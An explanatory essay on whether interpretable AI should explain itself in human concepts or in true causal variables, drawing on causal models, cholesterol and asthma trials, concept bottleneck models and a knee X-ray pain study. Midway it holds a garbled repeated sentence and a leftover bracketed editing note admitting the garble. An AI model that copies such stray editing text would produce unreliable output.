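# Should interpretable AI use human concepts or the true causal variables?

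## The question and the ideas it rests on

Interpretable AI research tries to make the reasoning of AI systems clear to people, either by building systems simple enough to follow or by explaining complicated ones afterwards. Every explanation needs a vocabulary, but the words people already use often don't name the causes of events. Shoppers pick apples by their redness, which is easy to see and a fair guide to ripeness. But biological processes in the fruit and the tree make an apple ripe, not its redness, and few shoppers could describe those processes. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use the apple to make the general point that the concepts people apply to what they see "may and often do differ" from the factors that produced it.

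A machine that graded apples could explain its grades using a human concept such as redness, which every buyer understands, or using the causal processes of ripening, which a grower could act on. The question is which vocabulary an interpretable AI should use when human concepts and the true causal variables differ, as they often do in medicine, physics and social life. It matters most to overseers, meaning any person or body that must predict, correct, check or answer for what an AI does, such as an engineer, a hospital or a regulator.

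### Human concepts

A human concept is a category that people already use and can apply. Redness is a folk concept that nearly everyone can use, while expert concepts take training. Marconato and colleagues mention "intraepithelial", a pathologist's word for being within the layer of cells that lines an organ. A doctor may need the word in an explanation, but most patients would not understand it. Even perception varies from person to person, since a colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped to cause the image they see. Human concepts therefore always belong to a particular group, and an explanation that works for one group may not work for another.

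A concept vocabulary is the set of variables used to explain a model's reasoning to people. Researchers turned to such vocabularies because earlier methods explained outputs only in terms of the raw input. One common method marks the pixels that most influenced an output. If it marks the car in a photograph of a red sports car, the viewer still cannot tell whether the output depended on the object being a car, being red or being sporty. Named concepts would settle that. Concept bottleneck models build them in by first predicting named concepts and then predicting the outcome from those concepts alone.

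A model's variable can have a human name without matching what people mean by it. Marconato and colleagues describe a test in which a person changes one factor they understand at a time, such as an object's colour or shape, and watches the model's internal variables. The person can safely call a variable "colour" if it stays the same when the other factors change and moves, on average, in one direction as the person adjusts the colour in one direction. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar condition. If enlarging an apple raises a person's judgement of its size, it must also raise the model's score for "size", but how much the score rises is a matter of convention. A variable that fails such a test but keeps its familiar name is arguably worse than an unnamed one, because overseers will think they understand it.

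### Causal variables and interventions

A causal variable is a quantity that changes other quantities in a definite way when something changes it from outside and everything else remains free to respond. This definition comes from interventionist theories of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys. Critics object that it is circular, because manipulating a thing already means causing it to change, and defenders mostly accept that it does not reduce causation to anything simpler. One rival account requires a continuous physical process, such as a transfer of energy, to link a cause to its effect, so a gardener's failure to water a plant cannot cause the plant's death. Interventionists say it can, because watering the plant would have changed the outcome. The interventionist sense is the useful one for oversight, because an overseer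 wants to know what would happen if something were different.

Causal claims are usually written as a structural causal model, a formalism that owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model consists of a set of inside variables that it explains, a set of outside variables that it takes as given, an equation for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. The equations run in one direction only. In *The Eight Pillars of Causal Wisdom*, Pearl (2017) contrasts y = βx + u, which can be rearranged to put x on the left, with y ← βx + u, which means that x helps determine y and does not imply the reverse.

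Take air pressure A, a barometer reading B and the occurrence of a storm S. Pressure drives both of the others, and neither of them affects the other:

A ← U₁
B ← f(A, U₂)
S ← g(A, U₃)

U₁ stands for whatever determines the pressure, U₂ for faults in the barometer, and U₃ for everything besides pressure that helps cause a storm. Suppose, for illustration, that pressure is low on 20% of days. The barometer reads "low" on 95% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others. Storms occur on 50% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others. The overall chance of a storm is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%.

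Now someone sees that the barometer reads "low". It reads low on 23% of days (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), and 9.7% of days have both a low reading and a storm (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05). The observed reading is good evidence of a storm, with P(S | B = low), the chance of a storm given that reading, equal to 0.097 / 0.23, or about 42%.

Suppose instead that someone pushes the needle to "low" by hand, which Pearl writes as do(B = low). To work out the effect, one replaces the equation for B with B = low and leaves the other equations alone. This removes the arrow from pressure to reading, so the reading no longer gives any information about the pressure, and P(S | do(B = low)) is 14%, the same as the chance of a storm before anyone touched the instrument. Intervening on the pressure itself, do(A = low), would raise the chance to 50%. The barometer reading predicts storms well but,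 unlike air pressure, is not a causal variable for them.

It also matters how the barometer needle is moved to "low". Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, points out that an experimenter who lowered the reading by lowering the air pressure would see more storms and might wrongly conclude that the needle causes them. A proper intervention on one variable can affect the other only through the variable it sets. Giving patients a pill fails this condition if the act of treatment itself makes them feel better. The intervention doesn't have to be possible in practice. The claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides is about what would happen if the moon's pull changed, even though no one can move the moon.

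Correlations alone are often not enough to determine which causal model is correct. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X affects Y, with Y = aX + U, and both affect Z, with Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + W, where W = cU + V. The rewritten system implies the same correlations among X, Y and Z, but Y no longer appears in the equation for Z. If an outside intervention raises Y by one unit, the original system predicts that Z changes by c, while the rewritten one predicts no change. An AI trained only to reproduce the correlations could fit either system.

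### Causes in the world and causes in the model

People who ask for "the true causal variables" may mean domain causes, which produce events in the world, as low pressure produces storms, or model causes, which are the internal states that produce the AI's output. People often confuse the two in this debate. A trained neural network is itself a mechanism that one can write as a structural causal model. Karimi (2026) does this in *Position* by treating the network's layers and outputs as the variables inside the model and the particular input as given from outside. Researchers can intervene on a network far more easily than on the weather, by overwriting an internal value and letting the rest of the computation run.

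An AI might forecast storms from photographs of a barometer. If one of its internal states tracks the needle's position, and overwriting that state changes the forecast, then "storm forecast because the needle is low" correctly explains the model's output, even though the needle doesn't cause the weather. An explanation in terms of air pressure would fit the meteorology but misdescribe the model, which responds only to pictures of the needle. This matters if the needle sticks at "low" and the system starts forecasting a storm every morning. An overseer who knows only the meteorology can't work out why, while one who knows only what causes the model's forecasts has no reason to think it shouldn't rely on the needle.

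*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024)

[Correction: delete the unfinished sentence above, which I garbled. The paragraph should begin as follows.]

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between causes in the model and causes in the world "crucial but easily overlooked". Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers in explainable AI generally use "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise focuses on explaining the network itself, and counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that it matches the network's internal mechanisms as well as its input-output behavior. Some questions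 involve both kinds of cause. For example, a rejected loan applicant who asks what to change needs to know which inputs the lender's model responds to and what in their life would alter those inputs.

### What an overseer needs

Barbiero and colleagues write that people want to use an interpretable model to simulate its output, control it, verify its decisions, debug its failures and comply with the law. Afroogh and colleagues mention regulators who require accountability and users who want to contest wrong decisions. For an overseer, these goals reduce to four needs.

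1. To predict behaviour in new situations. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, give this an exact form. A person can translate the input into familiar terms and predict the output, or can run the model and translate its output, and the two routes should arrive at the same answer. Nobody can check this case by case, since a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. A useful vocabulary has to compress.
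2. To correct the system by intervening. Changing a variable in the explanation has to change the result in the way the overseer expects. To alter the AI's output, the variable must correspond to a model cause; to alter events, it must be a domain cause.
3. To notice what is wrong or missing. Familiar concepts make wrong values easy to spot, because a person can look and disagree. They give less help with a factor that lies outside the vocabulary altogether.
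4. To hold someone to account. A court, a regulator or the person affected must be able to understand the stated reason and dispute it. Often they must also be able to ask whether the decision would have gone otherwise had some fact been different.

### How the two vocabularies can differ

Human concepts and true causal variables sometimes coincide. Temperature is an everyday concept and also a good causal variable, because it groups many arrangements of molecules that respond to heating in much the same way. Researchers call this kind of grouping causal abstraction. Concepts and causal variables can also differ in four ways, each of which causes a different kind of problem.

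One concept may combine several causes. Total cholesterol is a standard medical measurement, but *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* judges it unsuitable as a cause in the study it discusses, because the instruction to change it is ambiguous. It can be changed in more than one way, and those ways may have different effects.

A cause may also have no name. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that AlphaGo may have been responding to a general pattern in the board position that people had no concept for. An explanation limited to existing words would have to leave such a pattern out or call it by the name of something else.

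Several sets of variables may fit equally well. A bath with two taps has a hot flow h and a cold flow c, but it can also be described by the total flow t = h + c and the difference d = h − c. Any outcome that depends on the flows as ah + bc depends on the new pair as ½(a + b)t + ½(a − b)d, so the arithmetic gives no reason to call either pair the real one. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends a result by the philosopher Peter Spirtes showing that two sets of variables can describe one causal system equivalently, which suggests that no set is the correct one. The problem of identifiability is whether the available evidence singles out one set. Equivalent descriptions make the phrase "the true causal variables" harder to defend, but not impossible. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that different variables lead researchers to different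 causal conclusions, but argues that some choices are still better than others.

Finally, social practice may create the category, with race as the main example. Institutions and individuals sort people into races and treat them accordingly, and this sorting has real effects. But it is far from clear what it would mean to intervene to set a person's race, or which of the many things tied to race would have to change.

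### The main positions

Barbiero and colleagues give priority to human concepts, holding that a model's variables should mean what they mean to the people who use it. Karimi instead treats the causal model governing a system as the ground truth that explanations should approximate. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) proposes combining the two through causal explanations in an understandable vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues want new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn and some for machine concepts that people should learn. They reject the view that larger models will come to share human concepts without special effort. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify what AI systems do, instead of relying on explanations produced after the fact.

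## Total cholesterol and asthma: medical categories that combine different causes

Doctors often use one category for things that have different causes. Total cholesterol is the sum of the cholesterol in several kinds of particle in the blood, and asthma is a single diagnosis for patients whose airways become inflamed in different ways. An AI that explained its advice in these terms would be easy to follow, but acting on the explanation can have very different results depending on which particles carry the cholesterol or how the airways are inflamed.

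### Two ways to lower total cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins, the best known of which are low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). On the textbook account, LDL cholesterol helps plaque build up in the arteries and HDL helps clear it away. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease and tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some of these experiments and increased it in others. Diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL both raise the total, but they affect the heart differently.

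In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's new value doesn't determine the values of its underlying causes. Lowering total cholesterol to 180 is ambiguous in this sense.

Some invented numbers show how much the ambiguity can matter. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 60, for a total of 200, and that the risk of heart disease follows the score 2 × LDL − HDL. The patient's score is 220. There are two simple ways to bring the total down to 180:

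- Lower LDL by 20. The score becomes 2 × 120 − 60 = 180, a fall of 40.
- Lower HDL by 20. The score becomes 2 × 140 − 40 = 240, a rise of 20.

If x of the 20 points come from LDL and the rest from HDL, the score changes by 20 − 3x. Risk therefore rises whenever less than a third of the drop comes from LDL, even though the blood test shows the same improvement in every case.

Spirtes and Scheines use a hypothetical population in which HDL and LDL are each either high or low. Total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high.

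| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people who happen to have medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease. But a treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium leaves the patient with a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on how the treatment works.

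Even a randomised trial doesn't remove this ambiguity. It tests one way of changing the total, and its data don't show that another drug with the same effect on the total might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines call the trial's single answer misleading. They prefer to give the range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying causes, or answer "can't tell".

Data can sometimes reveal that a category combines different causes. In the same example, HDL also causes a second disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. The figures imply that, among people with a medium total, 36% of those with the second disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. If heart disease risk depended only on the total, these two rates would be equal. An overseer could notice the difference without measuring HDL or LDL. It would be a warning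 sign rather than proof, since another shared cause of the two diseases could produce the same pattern.

A category like total cholesterol can be a sound causal variable for one outcome and a poor one for another. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version in which the risk of heart disease is 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium total regardless of how much of it is HDL, and 80% at a high total. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on the second disease, which depends on HDL alone.

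*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses the abstract invariance condition, the general rule that two detailed states may share one coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. Researchers usually assume that the condition holds, but it's hard to verify because they rarely know the true detailed model.

### Keeping the total and repairing the model

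Some researchers would keep the combined category but have the modeller specify how an intervention on the total is carried out, as *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires. "Lower total cholesterol with one of these diets" is a much better instruction if all the listed diets affect LDL and HDL in similar ways. The model's error grows if any diet is allowed.

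Xia and Bareinboim instead treat a coarse value as a mixture of the detailed states it might stand for. In their example, customers on one cheap insurance plan get 90% of claims approved, and customers on another get 10%. At one company, 80% of cheap-plan customers are on the first plan, compared with 20% at a second company. The average approval rate for a "cheap plan" is then 74% at the first company and 26% at the second. These averages are usable until a company changes its mix of plans. An average effect of "lowering total cholesterol" would have the same weakness, because a new drug could change the mix of ways doctors lower it.

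A model can also include both the total and its parts. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) does this by requiring the total to equal HDL plus LDL plus VLDL, a third kind of cholesterol. This constraint excludes impossible interventions, such as setting all three parts and a total that doesn't match them. This is probably the cleanest solution, but it only works if the parts are already known.

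A defender of total cholesterol could also dismiss any diet trial that contradicts the model by saying that the diet must have changed something besides the total. This is a bad defense because it would make the model impossible to refute. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that if researchers count an action as a proper intervention only when it leaves everything else as the model says it should, every model that fits the observational data will pass every experiment.

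### Asthma and the mepolizumab trials

Total cholesterol combines quantities within one patient, whereas asthma groups together patients whose disease works differently. Some patients have many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in their airways, and others have few. The antibody mepolizumab lowers the number of eosinophils by blocking the signalling protein interleukin-5. Because it acts on a fairly specific variable, its trials show what can happen when researchers choose patients by a broad category and then by a narrower one.

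*A study to evaluate safety and efficacy of mepolizumab* (2007) used the broad category of asthma, enrolling 362 patients who still had symptoms despite inhaled steroids. Patients were randomly assigned to three monthly infusions of placebo or one of two doses of the drug. The drug reduced eosinophils in both blood and sputum, as intended, but the trial found no significant improvement in lung function, symptoms or quality of life. Attacks became somewhat less frequent at the higher dose, though the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.065). From this trial alone, readers might have concluded that eosinophils matter little in asthma.

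Later researchers looked for patients in whom eosinophils were more likely to be the problem. *Mepolizumab and exacerbations of refractory eosinophilic asthma* (2009) enrolled 61 people with hard-to-treat eosinophilic asthma and a history of repeated severe attacks. Over 50 weeks, the 29 patients on mepolizumab averaged 2.0 severe attacks, compared with 3.4 for the 32 on placebo. The estimated reduction was 43%, but because the trial was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 68%.

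*Mepolizumab for severe eosinophilic asthma (DREAM)* (2012), a much larger trial, confirmed the benefit. It randomised 621 patients at 81 centres in 13 countries to placebo or one of three doses, with 13 infusions given four weeks apart. Patients on placebo had 2.40 significant attacks a year. Those on the low, middle and high doses had 1.24, 1.46 and 1.15, reductions of 48%, 39% and 52%.

The better category may not explain the whole difference, because the later patients also had more severe disease and a record of attacks, and they took the drug for about a year. Comparisons within the later trials are more convincing. *Baseline Characteristics of Patients Enrolled in Clinical Trials of Biologics* describes a secondary analysis of DREAM and a follow-up trial. The drug reduced attacks by 52% in patients with at least 150 eosinophils per microlitre of blood and by 70% in those with at least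 500, and it worked less well below 150. Such a pattern is easy to miss in a broad trial. For example, if all patients had attacks equally often, and a drug halved attacks in a third of them and did nothing for the rest, the average reduction would be about 17%.

"Eosinophilic asthma" is still a combined category. According to *Response to mepolizumab treatment is sustained across 4-weekly dosing periods*, patients could qualify for DREAM with a high eosinophil count in the blood, a high count in sputum, a high level of nitric oxide in the breath, or asthma that worsened after a small cut in their regular medication. These signs are not interchangeable, because the blood count helped predict who would benefit and the sputum count did not, even though sputum comes from the airways, where the disease is.

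"Improvement" in asthma also combines different outcomes. In the 2009 trial, mepolizumab prevented attacks without significantly improving symptoms or lung function. *Severe asthma*, a review of such treatments, suggests that in some patients symptoms probably don't track the risk of attacks. An AI's prediction of whether mepolizumab would "improve asthma" would therefore need to specify the group of patients and the measure of improvement.

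### When the refined variable is wrong too

After researchers split cholesterol into LDL and HDL, the obvious next step was to lower LDL and raise HDL. ILLUMINATE tested a drug that does this, torcetrapib, in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. The drug raised HDL by about 70% and lowered LDL by about 25%, but patients who took it had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and more of them died, so the manufacturer stopped the trial early, in 2006. The same changes in HDL and LDL would cut the risk score of the imaginary patient above from 220 to 108.

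Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so it wasn't a clean intervention on HDL in the sense that Woodward requires, and the result didn't prove that HDL gives no protection. But dalcetrapib, a related drug that raised HDL with little effect on LDL, also failed to prevent heart attacks. Genetic studies also suggest that raising HDL doesn't prevent them. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without a variant resembles a lifelong randomized trial. People with a variant that raises HDL without changing other blood fats had heart attacks about as often as everyone else, whereas variants that lower LDL do reduce the risk.

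Most specialists now see the level of HDL cholesterol as mainly a marker of risk. They attribute the harm to particles that contain the protein apolipoprotein B, which include LDL and VLDL but not HDL. Each of these particles has one molecule of the protein, so measuring the protein counts the particles. Some particles hold more cholesterol than others, so two patients with the same LDL cholesterol can have different numbers of particles. This makes LDL cholesterol a somewhat imprecise measure of the cause.

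Laboratories often don't measure LDL directly. *Causal Models with Constraints* explains that they infer VLDL from triglycerides, another blood fat, and then use that figure with the measured total cholesterol and HDL to estimate LDL. The estimate of LDL, the supposedly better variable, therefore depends on total cholesterol and on the assumption that VLDL can be inferred from triglycerides.

Researchers who work on causal models have been slow to accept the change. In 2025, Xia and Bareinboim still described it as known that HDL reduces heart disease. Their mathematical point still holds, since it requires only two parts with different effects. But an AI that learned causal relationships from such papers would learn an outdated account of HDL.

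### Connecting human concepts with a causal graph

An ordinary concept bottleneck model feeds every concept straight into its prediction. If it uses "smoker" and "cough" to predict lung cancer, a reader might think that treating the cough would lower the risk. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent such mistakes by keeping the human concepts and arranging them in a causal graph. Their automated pipeline has three stages:

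1. *Find the concepts.* A language model lists concepts relevant to the task, and filters remove those that are too long, too similar to others or missing from the data. For images, a second model labels each picture by how well it matches each concept.
2. *Build the graph.* A search algorithm finds which concepts the data connect, and leaves a connection without a direction where the data can't settle it. A language model, supplied with retrieved documents, then directs or deletes each of these connections. It answers each question ten times, and the most common answer wins.
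3. *Train the predictor.* A neural network turns the input into a list of numbers for each concept, called an embedding. Concepts with no causes in the graph get their values directly from their embeddings. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its causes, and its embedding sets the weights afresh for each case.

The graphs were much better than the flat arrangement of an ordinary model, but still far from perfect. On a network of proteins with 17 true connections, the flat arrangement had 23 errors, the search algorithm alone had 17, and the full pipeline had 7. On a weather network with 66 connections, 22 errors remained, and the language model removed none.

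The causal model was also about as accurate as an opaque network. In detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, it scored 80.5%, compared with 80.0% for the opaque network and 76.6% for a simple concept bottleneck model. When De Felice and colleagues removed every concept except smoking and breathlessness from a small medical dataset, the simple concept model fell to 56.0%, while the causal model scored 70.8% and the opaque network 71.0%.

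That last result offers limited reassurance because the causal model's embeddings carried the missing information, which let it predict almost as well without the names of most of the relevant causes. An older type of concept model with embeddings but no causal graph scored 69.7%, so the graph can't explain much of the accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the causal model doesn't account for how much such unnamed information contributes to a prediction. It also cites work suggesting that models built on embeddings are inherently prone to concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries more information than its name implies.

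Accuracy also gives almost no evidence that the graph is right. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any prediction whatever graph it uses. When they corrupted every connection in the weather network, accuracy fell only from about 74% to 72%. They present this as robustness, which is fair if the user wants only predictions. But a model that predicts well can still give an overseer a false causal explanation.

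The graph made more difference when De Felice and colleagues corrected the model's wrong concept values, because the causal model passed each correction on to later concepts. It gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than the models it was compared with. In another test, every odd digit in the training images was green, and the colours were reversed afterwards. The language model had removed the false link between colour and oddness from the graph. Once the researchers corrected the digit that the causal model had identified, it correctly classified digits as odd or even about 90% of the time.

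These corrections act on model causes, not domain causes: a doctor who corrects a misread "smoker" label hasn't made the patient stop smoking.

One experiment resembles the cholesterol problem. In an invented hiring task based on photographs of faces, an applicant counted as "qualified" if they were attractive, or wore both heavy makeup and lipstick. The model's hiring decision depended on being qualified and having a pointed nose. When the researchers fixed the value of "qualified", the effect of attractiveness on hiring dropped to exactly zero in the causal model, but not in the other models. The effect disappeared because the researchers had designed the task so that attractiveness could affect hiring only through "qualified". It didn't matter how an applicant qualified, just as it wouldn't matter how total cholesterol fell if risk depended only on the total.

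Real total cholesterol doesn't work that way. Suppose the model's graph contained only diet, total cholesterol and heart risk. For the imaginary patient with a total of 200 and a risk score of 220, the model could learn a weight of 1.1, which predicts the score exactly (1.1 × 200 = 220). If someone then sets the total to 180, the model uses the same weight and predicts 198, a fall of 22. But the score should fall by 40 if only LDL drops, and rise by 20 if only HDL drops. The model's prediction is right only if LDL and HDL both fall by a tenth, and the explanation doesn't include that assumption.

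A graph over combined categories therefore can't separate the causes within them by itself. They are separated only if the language model suggests LDL and HDL as concepts in the first stage of the pipeline. Today it probably would, because the medical literature names them, but in an area where nobody had yet made the distinction, it would have little basis for suggesting it. The second stage can't make up for a missing distinction, because it doesn't let the model answer that the effect depends on how a concept is changed. Its instructions ask whether changing one concept changes the other, and allow only three answers: the first affects the second, the second affects the first, or neither affects the other.

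*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) replaces the trained approximation with exact calculation over the graph. This guarantees that the model follows its graph, but its results about total cholesterol are still ambiguous because the total combines different causes.

### What overseers lose either way

If a hospital's AI explains its treatment recommendations through total cholesterol, staff can check the figure against a blood test and patients will recognise it. But a good recommendation and a harmful one can come with the same explanation, "this will bring your total down to 180". A later audit might also miss the difference, because the total did fall. Explaining recommendations through the broad diagnosis of asthma could lead the hospital to reject mepolizumab as nearly useless, and patients whose attacks it would have halved would go without it.

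The narrower variables help staff predict effects better and choose suitable treatments, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Patients know whether they are breathless, but they can't feel their eosinophil count. A patient who is denied mepolizumab because their count is 140 would have to dispute a laboratory result and a threshold, probably with a specialist's help. A patient whose count falls might feel no better and reasonably doubt that the treatment is working.

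Newer variables can also make a mistaken explanation more persuasive. An AI built in 2005 to reason about LDL and HDL would probably have recommended torcetrapib, and its explanation would have matched what many cardiologists believed. But in the imaginary patient, torcetrapib would have raised total cholesterol slightly, from 200 to 207, so the cruder measure would, by luck, have counted against the drug.

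## Knee X-rays: what doctors' concepts leave out

Researchers eventually named the different causes that "total cholesterol" and "asthma" had combined. But in X-rays of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, a neural network has found something that helps predict pain and that nobody can yet name. Radiologists usually rate the disease with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends on features such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Two groups trained networks on the same US collection of knee X-rays, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. One group's network predicted the grade using radiologists' concepts, and the other's predicted how much pain patients reported.

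### Predicting the grade from named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design and gave it its current name. The model has two stages. The first, g, turns an X-ray x into ten numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each clinical concept. The second, f, turns those numbers into a predicted grade, ŷ = f(ĉ). Because f receives only the ten numbers, the X-ray can affect the prediction only through them.

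Almost any neural network can become a concept bottleneck model. The developer resizes one layer to ten units and adds a training penalty whenever a unit's value differs from the radiologist's score for its concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

1. *Independent.* The second stage learns from the radiologists' true scores, and the first stage learns separately to predict those scores.
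2. *Sequential.* The first stage learns to predict the scores, and the second then learns from its predictions, mistakes included.
3. *Joint.* Both stages learn together by minimising the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the concept values drift from their names if that improves the grade. With λ at zero, the model is an ordinary network.

The dataset had 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 after the researchers merged the two lowest grades. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.435 for the independent model, 0.418 for the other two, and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so restricting the model to ten named concepts did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network.

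The bottleneck did reduce accuracy somewhat in a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Knees were probably easier because radiologists use the knee concepts themselves to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that the grade depends on. The knee result shows that a network can learn the radiologists' rule, but not that the rule captures everything important about a knee.

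The model appeals to an overseer mainly because it can be corrected. Suppose the second stage computes the grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, with each concept scored from 0 to 3. The model scores an X-ray 2 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so it predicts a grade of 2.4. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, the prediction falls to 1.2. The real second stage was a small neural network, but corrected scores feed into it in the same way.

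Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's values with the scores in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But no radiologist worked with the model, and a real one would sometimes correct the wrong thing.

Correcting the concept values doesn't always help. With λ lowered from 1 to 0.01 in the joint model, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The units kept their concept names, but the second stage had learned to use values that no longer quite matched those concepts.

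As with the "smoker" label, correcting a concept's value doesn't change the patient, but it can improve the prediction even if the concept isn't a cause. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict osteoarthritis well even though making a patient's knee swell wouldn't give them the disease.

One alternative is to train an ordinary network and look for the doctors' concepts inside it afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a concept from a network's internal values. The ordinary network predicted the grade nearly as well as the bottleneck models, but its internal values matched the doctors' concepts less closely. The best probe had a typical error of 0.68 on the knee concepts, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

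### Predicting pain without a list of concepts

The grade is a poor guide to pain. Many people with little visible damage have painful knees, and some with severe damage feel almost no pain. Black patients in the United States also report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Their extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation, or from physical problems in the knee that the grade misses. The second explanation is plausible partly because doctors developed the grade decades ago in white British populations.

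A network that *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* credits to Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations. It learned to predict each patient's own pain rating from an X-ray. The rating came from a questionnaire and ran from 0 (worst pain) to 100. The team trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. During training it also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists score, which steered it towards medically relevant parts of the image. But it didn't have to compute its pain prediction from those features, so it had no concept values for a doctor to correct.

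Among the test patients, Black patients' average pain rating was 10.6 points worse than everyone else's (97% of the others were white). The gap shrank only to 9.7 points among patients with the same grade, but to 6.1 among patients with the same learned score. The score also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain rating | Share the grade accounts for | Share the learned score accounts for |
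|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The grade could plausibly account for 3% to 16% of the racial gap, and the learned score for 33% to 56%.

This comparison slightly favors the learned score. The network was trained to predict pain and the grade wasn't designed to, so the score's advantage might come from its different target rather than from using information outside the doctors' list of features. A better comparison uses the 22% of observations that included an MRI scan. For these, doctors' MRI ratings and X-ray features together explained 16% of the variation in pain, while the learned score explained 20% using the X-ray alone. The score was also just as strongly related to pain after the team held the radiologists' X-ray features constant.

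Those features accounted for 73% of the variation in the learned score, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The radiologists had scored most of the features only in patients who developed clear osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the team entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the unexplained variation may therefore come from the network responding to mild versions of these features that nobody had recorded.

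The team tested several simpler explanations for the score's advantage. The score still predicted pain better than the grade when they divided it into five levels to make it equally coarse, so its finer scale didn't fully explain the advantage. It also predicted pain better among Black patients and among other patients separately, so it wasn't just detecting race from the X-ray. When the network was trained on data from four hospitals and tested on patients from a fifth, the score accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. When the training data included no Black patients, the score reduced the gap only 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for equally large, diverse training sets.

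None of these tests identifies what the network responds to. The team covered one patch of an X-ray at a time with the image's average shade of grey to see which patches changed the prediction. The important patches were in and around the joint, where a radiologist would look anyway, so the heat map shows a location but not what is wrong there.

The tests don't show that the unnamed feature causes pain, either. Knee damage could cause both the pain and the pattern on the X-ray. But years of pain could also change how someone walks, and so change the bones. Or heavy work could change how the knee looks and cause pain in some other way. The team concluded that much of the extra pain among disadvantaged patients comes from inside the knee. That may well be right, but a successful prediction can't establish it. The score also leaves most of the variation in pain unexplained. Across all the test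 patients, it accounted for 16% of that variation, compared with 10% for the grade.

The difference could still affect treatment. If surgeons considered a knee replacement only for patients with both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the grade and 22% under the learned score. The total number of knees counted as severe was the same in both cases, because the team set the threshold to match. These figures come from a calculation rather than a trial, and nobody knows whether the additional patients would benefit. Surgery would help them only if it removed the cause of their pain.

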